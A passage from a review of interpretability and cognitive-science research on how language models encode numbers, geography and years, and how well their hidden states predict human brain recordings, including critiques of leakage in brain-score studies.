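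Changing the numbers in the training text could separate these explanations, and Fu and colleagues did this for periodic codes. They replaced every number with one drawn at random, which kept the overall frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its context. The periodic components remained, but the classifier for the last digit fell to chance. When they instead swapped whole sequences of numbers between texts, which preserved the order of neighbouring numbers, the classifier's κ was 0.29. Frequency can therefore explain why the components exist but not why a model can tell last digits apart. Cacioli did not train models on altered text, so the evidence that frequency causes compression is only correlational.

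If models have a human-like number sense, their comparisons should also depend on ratios. Cacioli tested this with amounts in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when the larger amount was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 percent when it was three times the smaller. He used such results to estimate each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference it needed to tell two amounts apart. The estimates were 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence intervals were very wide (0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen).

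Mistral had a similar logarithmic arrangement but a Weber fraction of 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on absolute differences than on ratios. It scored 50 percent even on plain digits because it kept choosing the same answer position. Llama and Mistral also arranged durations and lengths logarithmically but compared them no better than chance. Those questions mixed units, such as seconds and minutes, so the models may have had trouble converting between them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also treats numbers and units as separate parts of the comparison.

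### Whether models use these codes

Several researchers have changed the hidden states to test whether these codes affect a model's answers. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the hidden state to the opposite side of the circle for one digit. For the tens digit, this should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. A comparable change along a single linear direction for value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The digit code therefore influences the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in another form, or had already passed on some of the information before the change.

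Cacioli instead shifted Llama's hidden states along a direction for log magnitude while the model compared amounts. At layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the arrangement was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The late effect is 0.1 points in the paper's table and 1.1 points in its text, but both are small. Another weakness is that he fitted the direction to only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions fit perfectly. The model might also use magnitude in the later layers in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't reveal.

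Larger effects may be possible with other directions or questions. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They used regression to find the part of the hidden states that contained the relevant numbers, and changing that part altered the models' answers.

These experiments don't show that one code is more important than another, because the tasks require different levels of precision. A model needs every digit to repeat 375, but a rough estimate of size is often enough to compare three dozen with twenty-eight.

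## Places and dates

People's mental maps contain systematic errors. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) describes the best-known example, from an experiment that Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe published in 1978. People in San Diego, California, drew the direction to Reno, Nevada, on a circle with north at the top. Most drew it towards the northeast, but Reno lies northwest of San Diego. Stevens and Coupe concluded that people remember that California is mostly west of Nevada and infer that its cities are too, rather than remembering how every pair of cities is arranged.

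Most studies of places and dates in language models test whether the hidden states contain the true latitude, longitude or year. This doesn't measure agreement with people, because a model that agreed with people about geography would make the same mistakes they do.

### Reading positions from names

In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together in text. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did something similar for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark note that the early studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

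Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea", "Fenway Park" and "Cleopatra", through Llama 2 and took the hidden state at each name's last token. They trained linear probes on these states with ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude of a place, or the date of a person's death, a work's release or a headline. The table shows R² on names the probes had not seen, at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

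| Names | Number of names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

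The probes improved from layer to layer through the first half of each model and then levelled off. The low scores for New York City are unsurprising because most of the places are obscure, such as individual schools and churches. Asking for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark also trained small neural networks as probes, which can detect nonlinear patterns. These networks never raised R² by more than 0.02 over linear probes and sometimes lowered it, so linear probes recover nearly all the information about position that these networks can.

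### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

A probe can produce a good map even if the model doesn't represent one. Suppose the hidden state for a Finnish town records only that the town is in Finland. A probe trained on true coordinates could learn where Finland is and place every Finnish town at the country's centre. If it did the same for every country, the result would look like a rough world map, but the geometry would come from the probe.

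To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any names from one country, state, borough, century, decade or year, then tested them on the missing names. For each of these names, they measured the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to its correct position than its own predicted position was. This error is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a random one. The figures below are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

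| Names | What the researchers left out | Error with it included | Error with it left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

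The errors for dates hardly changed. The error for countries more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, while the error for boroughs came close to 0.5. The probes usually placed a missing country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, but not at the right spot.

Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position itself. The hidden states could contain a hierarchy of categories instead of coordinates. For example, if they record that a Finnish town is Nordic, a probe that has learned where Sweden and Norway are could place the town near them.

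Models don't seem to use a shared coordinate system for relations first introduced in a prompt, such as who is whose daughter. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that models mainly store such relations as separate links between pairs and combine the links when a question requires it. The study did not test places that models had learned about in training, which they could represent differently.

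### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain how representations learned from text could form maps and calendars even if nobody writes down the coordinates. Their theory starts from the co-occurrence table M, whose top eigenvectors give the entries of static word vectors.

The main assumption is a symmetry. The value for two months depends only on the interval between them, so it is the same for January and March as for June and August. Take these invented values:

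| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value in M | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

A value of 0.6 means neighbouring months occur together almost twice as often as they would by chance. December and January are also one month apart, because the year wraps around.

An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape when we multiply it by M. To multiply, we replace each month's number with a sum over all twelve months' numbers, weighted by the values in M. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month i the number cos(30° × i). This wave is 1 in January, 0 in April and −1 in July. The months d steps before and after month i have the same weight, and their numbers add up to

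cos(30°(i − d)) + cos(30°(i + d)) = 2 cos(30°d) × cos(30°i)

This is month i's own number times a factor that depends only on d. Adding up all the intervals therefore multiplies the whole wave by a single number, its eigenvalue:

λ = 1.0 + 2(0.6 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0) = 2.34

The sine wave sin(30° × i) has the same eigenvalue. Waves with two cycles a year have an eigenvalue of 1.10, and those with three have 0.40, so faster waves matter less. A constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 3.0, but it can't distinguish the months because it has the same value for all of them.

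To get the vectors, we scale each wave to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the slowest pair, this gives month i the coordinates

( 0.62 cos(30°i), 0.62 sin(30°i) )

January is then at (0.62, 0), April at (0, 0.62), July at (−0.62, 0) and October at (0, −0.62). All twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. The next pair of waves adds a smaller circle that the months go around twice. When a third dimension is included, this bends the large circle into a saddle shape.

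### Years, maps and probes

Years do not form a loop, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles. The slowest wave rises across most of the range of years and the next slowest rises and then falls, so together they place the years along an open curve. For places, the waves run across the map in two directions.

This also explains why linear probes work. A probe for the year needs a weighted sum of waves that approximates a straight line. The slowest wave gives a rough date, and faster ones correct it. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, a linear probe's squared error can fall roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places, where r is the number of waves it uses. Halving this error takes about twice as many waves for dates and four times as many for places.

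They compared the theory with vectors computed from Wikipedia, using a method that closely approximates word2vec, and with hidden states from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The co-occurrence of months, and of years, did depend mainly on the interval. Both sets of vectors had the predicted shapes, with some informative exceptions:

- "May" was off the circle in the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma it joined the circle when the prompt began "The month of the year is".
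- The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which a very large number of Wikipedia articles discuss.
- Gemma's vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar, because the model processes each digit as a separate token.

For US states, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the country, as predicted. But Karkada and colleagues had to leave out Gemma's strongest pattern, which distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia. They also chose the parameters for the predicted map by eye, so the evidence for maps is less exact than the evidence for the calendar.

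### Months that never meet

The circle also remained in the test that simulated removing sentences that mention two months together. The paper's appendix shows that Karkada and colleagues did this by setting every table entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts. They used vectors of 1,000 entries for this test.

Seasonal words made up for the missing entries. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a table with only the months, adding ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. In the theory, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it has almost no effect on the strongest patterns.

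### Whether models use the positions

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that track time or place. One neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron to different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. They tested only these three titles, but the result shows that at least one component related to time can affect the output.

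Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested how GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each, represent places. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from the models' hidden states, then changed those states in small steps to move the predicted location towards the true one or away from it.

In the first test, a separate classifier predicted each city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Its accuracy rose when the researchers moved the predicted location towards the true one and fell when they moved it away. Random changes made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, though not enough to change its answer. Later layers therefore pass on location information. But the researchers trained the classifier themselves, so the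 test doesn't show that GPT-Neo uses this information to choose words.

The second test used the word GPT-Neo predicted after a city's name and "is located in the country of". Moving the hidden state towards the city's true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so its accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. But moving 80 steps away from the true location may also produce a hidden state unlike any the model normally computes, which could make it answer any question badly. A comparison with equally large random changes could separate these explanations, but they report none for this test.

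Chen and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes clearly outperformed linear ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark did not find. Chen's group used smaller models and averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Testing models for human map errors

A high R² doesn't show whether a model makes the human mistake of placing Reno east of San Diego. The best R² for US places is 0.864, which means a typical error of √(1 − 0.864), or 37 percent of the standard deviation of the true coordinates. That is probably larger than the difference in longitude between the two cities, so a model could place them in the wrong order and still score high.

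Fulman and colleagues looked for such errors by prompting GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B for the direction from one city to another. They repeated each of 14 questions ten times. In seven questions, the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents suggested a wrong answer. The table shows correct answers out of ten for five of the questions, and the totals for both sets of seven.

| Question | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
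| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego to Reno | northwest | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | northeast | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Portland (Oregon) to Toronto | southeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | southwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lisbon to New York | northwest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All seven misleading questions | – | 16% | 33% | 7% |
| The other seven questions | – | 86% | 86% | 89% |

The models' most common wrong answer for Reno was northeast, as it was for people. Most of Canada is north of the United States, and the models usually placed Toronto northeast of Portland, although it is farther south.

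Some of these errors are debatable. Fulman and colleagues compared positions on a flat map, but the shortest route from Rome to Philadelphia starts towards the northwest because the Earth is round. The shortest route from Portland to Toronto also starts north of due east, and the one from Monaco to Chicago starts north of due west. All three models scored 0 on these three questions. Without them, accuracy on the misleading questions rises to 28 percent for GPT-3.5, 58 percent for GPT-4 and 13 percent for Llama 2, well below each model's accuracy on the seven questions that were not misleading.

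The models seem to share some human distortions, but 14 questions are too few to show how closely their errors match people's, and no people took the same test. The three models are also several generations old. Fulman and colleagues suggest that the errors come partly from text, because writers share the same misconceptions and simplify geography.

GPT-4 could give the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction between them wrong. A model can therefore have accurate information about positions but make distorted judgments, so probes can score high on a model whose answers contain human-like errors.

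### Distances between years

People's sense of time may be distorted too, with the distant past seeming more compressed than recent years. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, looked for this in 12 models by having each one rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They tried to predict the ratings from three distances: the difference between the years' logarithms, the number of digits that differ, and the logarithmic distance from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the last of these is

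d(i, j) = | ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| |

If the years are on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead. With R set to 2025, some distances are:

| Years | Years apart | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 and 2020 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 1815 and 1820 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 1815 and 2015 | 200 | 3.04 |
| 2020 and 2030 | 10 | 3.22 |

This distance was the best predictor of the ratings of years in most of the models. When the prompt called the same values "numbers" instead of years, the ordinary logarithmic distance was usually the best predictor, as on the mental number line. The pattern around the present was clearer in larger models. In their hidden states, early layers mainly reflected the years as numbers, and later layers increasingly reflected distance from 2025.

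The evidence for a reference point is weaker than the evidence for compression. Li and colleagues fixed R at 2025 because fitting it to the data generally gave results they could not interpret. A separate method looked for the period in which neighbouring years seemed least similar. It found a fairly clear reference point, between 2010 and 2024, in only five models. The formula also has odd consequences, such as placing 2020 and 2030 farther apart than 1815 and 2015.

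The compression conflicts with the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume. If only the interval between two years mattered, 1815 and 1820 would be as far apart as 2015 and 2020. Both results could still be approximately right, because Karkada and colleagues looked at vectors for years from 1700 to 2020, while Li and colleagues used prompted ratings and almost half of their years were in the future. Text contains few distinct events for 2300 or 2400, which may be why the models rated future years as especially similar. Three text embedding models also placed far-future years close together, which supports this explanation.

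Li and colleagues call the pattern human-like because it resembles the Weber–Fechner law, under which equal differences seem smaller as a quantity grows. They collected no ratings from people, so the study can't show how well the models agree with human judgments of the same years.

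## Brain recordings

Most of the comparisons so far depend on people answering a question, such as how similar two colours are. For brain recordings, people only have to read or listen. An encoding model then predicts the recording from a language model's hidden states. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 recent studies, 22 of which used this method.

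### From a story to a score

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used public recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. The 49 English speakers heard a 94-minute audiobook in nine runs. Every two seconds, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) captured an image of changes in their blood oxygen level, which follow brain activity. The researchers averaged the signal within each of 416 brain regions, whereas many other studies separately analyse each voxel, a cube a few millimetres wide.

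The procedure for one region and one layer of the model was:

1. They ran the story through BERT one sentence at a time and took the hidden state for each word, a vector of 768 numbers.
2. They shifted and spread the vectors in time to allow for the delay of the blood signal.
3. They fitted a ridge regression from the vectors to the region's activity, using eight of the nine runs.
4. They used it to predict the ninth run, and correlated the prediction with the recording.
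5. They repeated this with each run as the test and averaged the nine correlations.

The second step is necessary because the blood signal peaks about five seconds after the brain activity that causes it. Yang and colleagues used a standard curve for this response. Another option is to let the regression learn the delay from copies of the vectors at several earlier times:

ŷ(t) = x(t)·b₀ + x(t−2)·b₂ + x(t−4)·b₄ + x(t−6)·b₆ + x(t−8)·b₈

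Here x(t) is the average vector for the words people heard around time t (in seconds), and each b is a list of weights. The prediction for the image at 20 seconds uses the words heard between about 12 and 20 seconds. With BERT, each region needs 5 × 768 = 3,840 weights, more than the roughly 2,500 images in eight runs, so the ridge penalty is essential.

Many researchers then divide the correlation by the noise ceiling. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, so its highest brain score of 0.65 corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21. Yang and colleagues report raw correlations, and their highest average for any large brain network was 0.038. A correlation that small accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variation in the signal, although it can still be statistically significant.

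### From single nouns to next-word prediction

Tom Mitchell and colleagues published an influential early model of this kind in 2008. Nine people looked at labelled drawings of 60 objects, such as celery and an aeroplane. The researchers described each noun by how often it occurred in text near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push". They fitted the model on 58 nouns, then used its predictions to match two brain images to the two remaining nouns. The matches were correct 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

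In 2016 Alexander Huth and colleagues applied the method to natural speech. Seven people listened to more than two hours of radio stories. Each word's vector recorded how often the word occurs near each of 985 common words. The model predicted activity in many parts of the cortex during a story not used to fit it. The researchers included the number of words per brain image and the speech sounds as separate predictors, so that they would not attribute the effects of these features to the word vectors.

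Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models, including large language models, on three datasets. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues later reanalysed the same data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (2024), and the table follows their description.

| Dataset | People | What they read or heard | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira, experiment 1 | 9 | 96 passages of 4 sentences | fMRI, one image per sentence |
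| Pereira, experiment 2 | 6 | 72 passages of 3 or 4 sentences | fMRI, one image per sentence |
| Fedorenko | 5 | 52 sentences of 8 words | 97 electrodes on the surface of the brain |
| Blank | 5 | 8 stories | fMRI, 1,317 images |

GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest brain score. On one dataset it reached the noise ceiling, meaning it accounted for all the variation that any model could explain. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Their conclusion fits the theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what comes next and uses its errors to correct itself.

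Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, offer a different explanation. Learning to predict words may be a good way to discover many useful features of language, such as word meanings and grammatical roles. If the brain needs the same features to understand speech, it would match a good model whether or not the brain itself predicts the next word.

### How neighbouring sentences leak the answer

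Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets for their encoding models, so a passage in the Pereira dataset could have three sentences in the training set and one in the test set. This is a problem because brain activity recorded a few seconds apart is similar even if the words have nothing in common. The blood signal and attention change slowly, and the scanner's measurements drift gradually.

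Take two passages with these invented responses in one voxel:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About lions | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| About hammers | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.9 |

Suppose the third sentence of each passage is in the test set. We can predict it without any language model by averaging the other three sentences in its passage, which gives 1.03 and −0.93. Feghhi and colleagues score predictions with

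R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

The squared errors of our predictions add up to 0.09. Always predicting the training average of 0.05 gives a sum of 2.29, so R² is 0.96. If we instead hold out the whole passage about hammers, we have no neighbouring sentences to average, so we can only predict the training average, and R² falls to 0.

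A regression on GPT2-XL's hidden states can do much the same as our averaging. The model receives the earlier sentences of a passage along with the current one, all on the same topic, so their hidden states are similar. The regression can then predict brain activity just by learning that it was high during the passage about lions.

Feghhi and colleagues measured this effect with features that contain no information about language. Each sentence has its own feature, which is highest for that sentence, lower for neighbouring sentences in the same passage, and 0 for sentences in other passages. With shuffled data, these features predicted brain activity in both Pereira experiments better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 82 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63 percent in the second.

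The choice of split also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers scored best with shuffled data, while the middle layers scored best with whole passages held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

The other datasets had the same problem to different degrees. On the Fedorenko data, the time features accounted for 57 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On the Blank data, the R² of the time features was about 104 times that of GPT2-XL. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole stories from the Blank data, GPT2-XL did not predict activity in any of the 60 regions significantly better than the training average did.

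Some of the similarity between brain responses within a passage could still be a response to meaning, because a person reading about lions thinks about lions throughout. A score from shuffled data can't separate this from slow drift. Holding out whole passages prevents a model from relying on either, so it has to predict the response to a new passage from what that passage has in common with others.

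### Sentence length, position and word vectors

Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and tested how much of GPT2-XL's remaining score simple features could explain. They started with the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, then added static word vectors, next separate vectors for the different senses of a word, and finally a representation of sentence structure. The last column shows how much of what GPT2-XL explained was also explained by the simpler features.

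| Features | R², experiment 1 | R², experiment 2 | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and position | 0.013 | 0.031 | 39% and 61% |
| + static word vectors | 0.025 | 0.040 | 81% and 90% |
| + word senses | 0.026 | 0.040 | 86% and 93% |
| + sentence structure | 0.027 | 0.043 | 90% and 98% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 | – |

In the second experiment, sentence length, position and static word vectors together predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, so most of GPT2-XL's score doesn't depend on how it combines words in context. But adding word vectors nearly doubled the R² in the first experiment, so the words themselves matter. These results weaken the claim that language models and brains share computations more than they weaken the idea that the vectors match something about word meaning.

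The shares also depend on how the researchers calculated them:

share = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) / (R² of GPT2-XL)

For this calculation they chose the best combination of features separately for each voxel. In the first experiment, length, position and word vectors together had an average R² of 0.0285, and adding GPT2-XL raised it to 0.0362. This increase of 0.0077 is about a quarter of the 0.0315 that GPT2-XL had alone, so the other three features account for 76 percent of GPT2-XL's R². The 81 percent in the table is the average of the participants' individual results after capping each at 100 percent.

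On the Fedorenko data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 percent of what GPT2-XL explained. Earlier research found that activity at these electrodes depends on position in the sentence, probably because people are building up its meaning, so this signal is not necessarily an artefact. But any features that track position can predict it, so GPT2-XL's ability to do so is poor evidence that the model builds up meaning in the same way.

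### Why untrained models had high scores

Schrimpf and colleagues also found fairly high brain scores for untrained models, whose weights are still random. This led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself makes a model's computations more brain-like.

Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the Pereira data. Sentence length and position accounted for 98 percent of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and all of it in the second. The model's sentence vectors reflect length because a step inside GPT-2 turns random numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, and the researchers added up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. If the average entry is 0.1, 8 tokens give a total of 0.8 and 16 give 1.6. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, and these vectors identify a sentence's position even if they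 are random.

The explanation for length applies to summed vectors, but earlier studies of this dataset used the vector of each sentence's last token. Feghhi and colleagues report that summing worked as well as using the last token, or better. The choice may still affect comparisons between models. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues report in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, a 2025 preprint since published in *Nature Communications*, that the extraction method can favour some classes of model over others.

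Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to many more models and methods on three widely used datasets. Position and word rate predicted the brain recordings about as well as trained models did, and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. When the researchers held out continuous stretches of data for testing, two of the main results from 2021 disappeared in these datasets. GPT-like models, which process text from left to right, no longer scored higher than BERT-like models, which use the words on both sides. Models that were better at predicting the next word no longer had higher brain scores.

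### Word content and word order

Carina Kauf and colleagues (2024) tested which aspects of a sentence affect brain scores. They changed the Pereira sentences before giving them to GPT2-XL, for example by scrambling the words or removing some of them, and compared the brain scores. Removing content words, such as nouns and verbs, lowered the scores much more than scrambling the word order. They concluded that most of the match between model and brain comes from the meanings of words, and little from syntax.

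Feghhi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled data. Leakage could produce the same pattern, because a scrambled sentence about lions still contains the word "lion", which is enough to identify its passage. But when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentence structure added only 4 to 5 percentage points to the share they could explain, which also fits the study's conclusion.

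Parra's experiment seems to support a larger role for structure, because removing word-position information from 19 language models lowered their brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra interprets the drop this way, but on the Pereira data, word position can raise a score without any analysis of syntax, as it does in the untrained models.

Parra also tested three models with a similar architecture trained on protein sequences instead of text, and the match with brain activity disappeared. Training on language therefore matters in this data, but the control doesn't isolate word meaning, because a model trained on proteins also can't detect when two sentences share a topic or contain the same common words.

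### Which results survive stricter tests

In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agrees that shuffled splits undermine the 2021 results but warns against dismissing the whole field. He checked a selection of other papers and found that most held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories. He calls the selection biased because it consists of work he knows well, and he took part in some of the studies.

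Nastase also notes that other researchers have found a relation between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger datasets. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found it in fMRI recordings from 100 people and in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from 95. Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories. The relation may therefore be real even though it disappears in the small datasets from 2021. Even so, it would not prove that the brain predicts words, because Antonello and Huth's explanation also accounts for it.

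The 2021 data are unusual in other ways. People read short, simple passages or isolated sentences, which may give a language model little opportunity to do better than word vectors. Schrimpf and colleagues also used only voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Nastase points out that an area can be active during every sentence without its activity varying with the sentence's meaning. Encoding models need that variation, and other studies have found it well outside these voxels.

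He suggests even harder tests, such as predicting the brain activity of a different person or the response to words that never occur in the training data. If "lion" occurs in both the training and test data, the regression can learn the brain's response to "lion" without learning anything about its relation to "tiger". If "lion" occurs only in the test data, the regression has to predict the response from other words with similar vectors. Mitchell and colleagues had already tested their model on unseen nouns in 2008.

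### The same story in three languages

Yang and colleagues compared the 49 English speakers with 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who heard the same story in their own languages. They held out one whole run each time to avoid the leakage that Feghhi and colleagues described. In all three languages, multilingual BERT significantly predicted activity in many of the same regions, including areas involved in language and memory.

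The match didn't depend much on which of the model's layers was used. In most brain regions, most pairs of BERT's layers showed no significant difference in how well they predicted activity. If the layers corresponded to successive stages of processing in the brain, early layers should best predict activity in the areas that process sound, and later layers in the areas that process meaning. The best layer for a region was fairly stable when the researchers resampled the participants within a language, but the regions where it was most stable differed between languages. GPT-2 gave similar results, and Mistral 7B showed clearer differences between layers in some areas, but neither model's layers followed the expected order.

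The results also don't support prediction as the explanation for the match. Yang and colleagues calculated how surprising each word was to the model at each layer:

surprisal = −ln P(word given its context)

A word with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 1.39, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. Average surprisal fell from layer to layer, with a sharp drop at the end, while brain scores followed a U-shaped curve. However, the paper also mentions "the superior predictive performance of the middle layers", which contradicts a U shape. A measure of how many independent dimensions the vectors use did not follow the brain scores either. This test only examines why some layers of BERT score higher than others, so it doesn't show whether people's brains predict words.

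FastText's static embeddings had slightly higher average scores than BERT in all three languages, but context still explained some additional variation. When the researchers put BERT's starting vectors and its last layer into the same regression, the last layer explained unique variation in 46 of the 416 regions, and the starting vectors did so in none.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT because it received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. A listener who hears "he" usually knows from earlier sentences that it means the little prince, but BERT's input often lacked that information. *The Little Prince* is also a simple story, so context may matter more in other texts.

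Part of the match may come from the timing of the words rather than their meaning. Word vectors can carry information about word rate because the predicted signal changes whenever the narrator pauses. The scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. Yang and colleagues removed signals related to head movement and slow drift, but they do not list word rate or the sound of the speech among their controls.

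### Models trained to predict brain activity badly

A correlation between hidden states and brain activity doesn't show whether the information they share is useful to the model. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove this information from the models and then tested their knowledge of language. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, with fMRI recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read 11 radio stories.

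They gave each model two outputs, one for words and one for brain activity, and trained it to minimise

L = 0.1 × (error in predicting words) + 10 × (error in predicting brain activity)

Training used the second error to adjust the brain output so that it predicted brain activity better, and to adjust the rest of the model so that its hidden states became less useful for that prediction. Training on the first error preserved the model's ability to predict words.

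This kind of training could damage a model regardless of what information it removes. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control models in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images so they no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if the two predicted words about equally well and the control predicted brain activity significantly better. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left pairs for six of the eight participants.

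They then trained classifiers on the hidden states for more than 200 tasks, such as identifying parts of speech or deciding which phrases refer to the same person. Overall, the control models did better on significantly more tasks than the models that predicted the brain badly. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama on both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it was not quite significant on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and the results on the radio stories were inconsistent because the training had removed less of the match with the brain. Averaged over all models, the differences within individual areas such as syntax and semantics were not significant.

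Merlin and Toneva's results support the claim that the information in hidden states that helps predict brain activity overlaps with the information that helps with linguistic tasks. This is weaker than their conclusion that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. If brain activity differs between nouns and verbs, for example, removing the information that predicts it also removes information about parts of speech. The control can't rule out this explanation, because shuffled images give the training no linguistic information to remove. A stricter control would remove some other property of the text that is equally easy to predict from the hidden states.

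Models trained to predict brain activity better outperformed the control models in every setting, but in some settings the original models, without this training, outperformed both. Part of the advantage over the controls may therefore come from damage to the controls.

### A reanalysis in which no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains*, set much stricter conditions. This single-author preprint from May 2026 introduces L-PACT, a framework that accepts a match between a model and the brain only if it passes four tests:

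- The model predicts brain activity better than simple features and better than the best of several control versions of the model.
- The way the model's features relate to different parts of the brain resembles the way those parts relate to each other.
- Removing one kind of information, such as sentence boundaries, mainly affects the brain signals related to it.
- The score is high enough relative to how well brain recordings predict each other.

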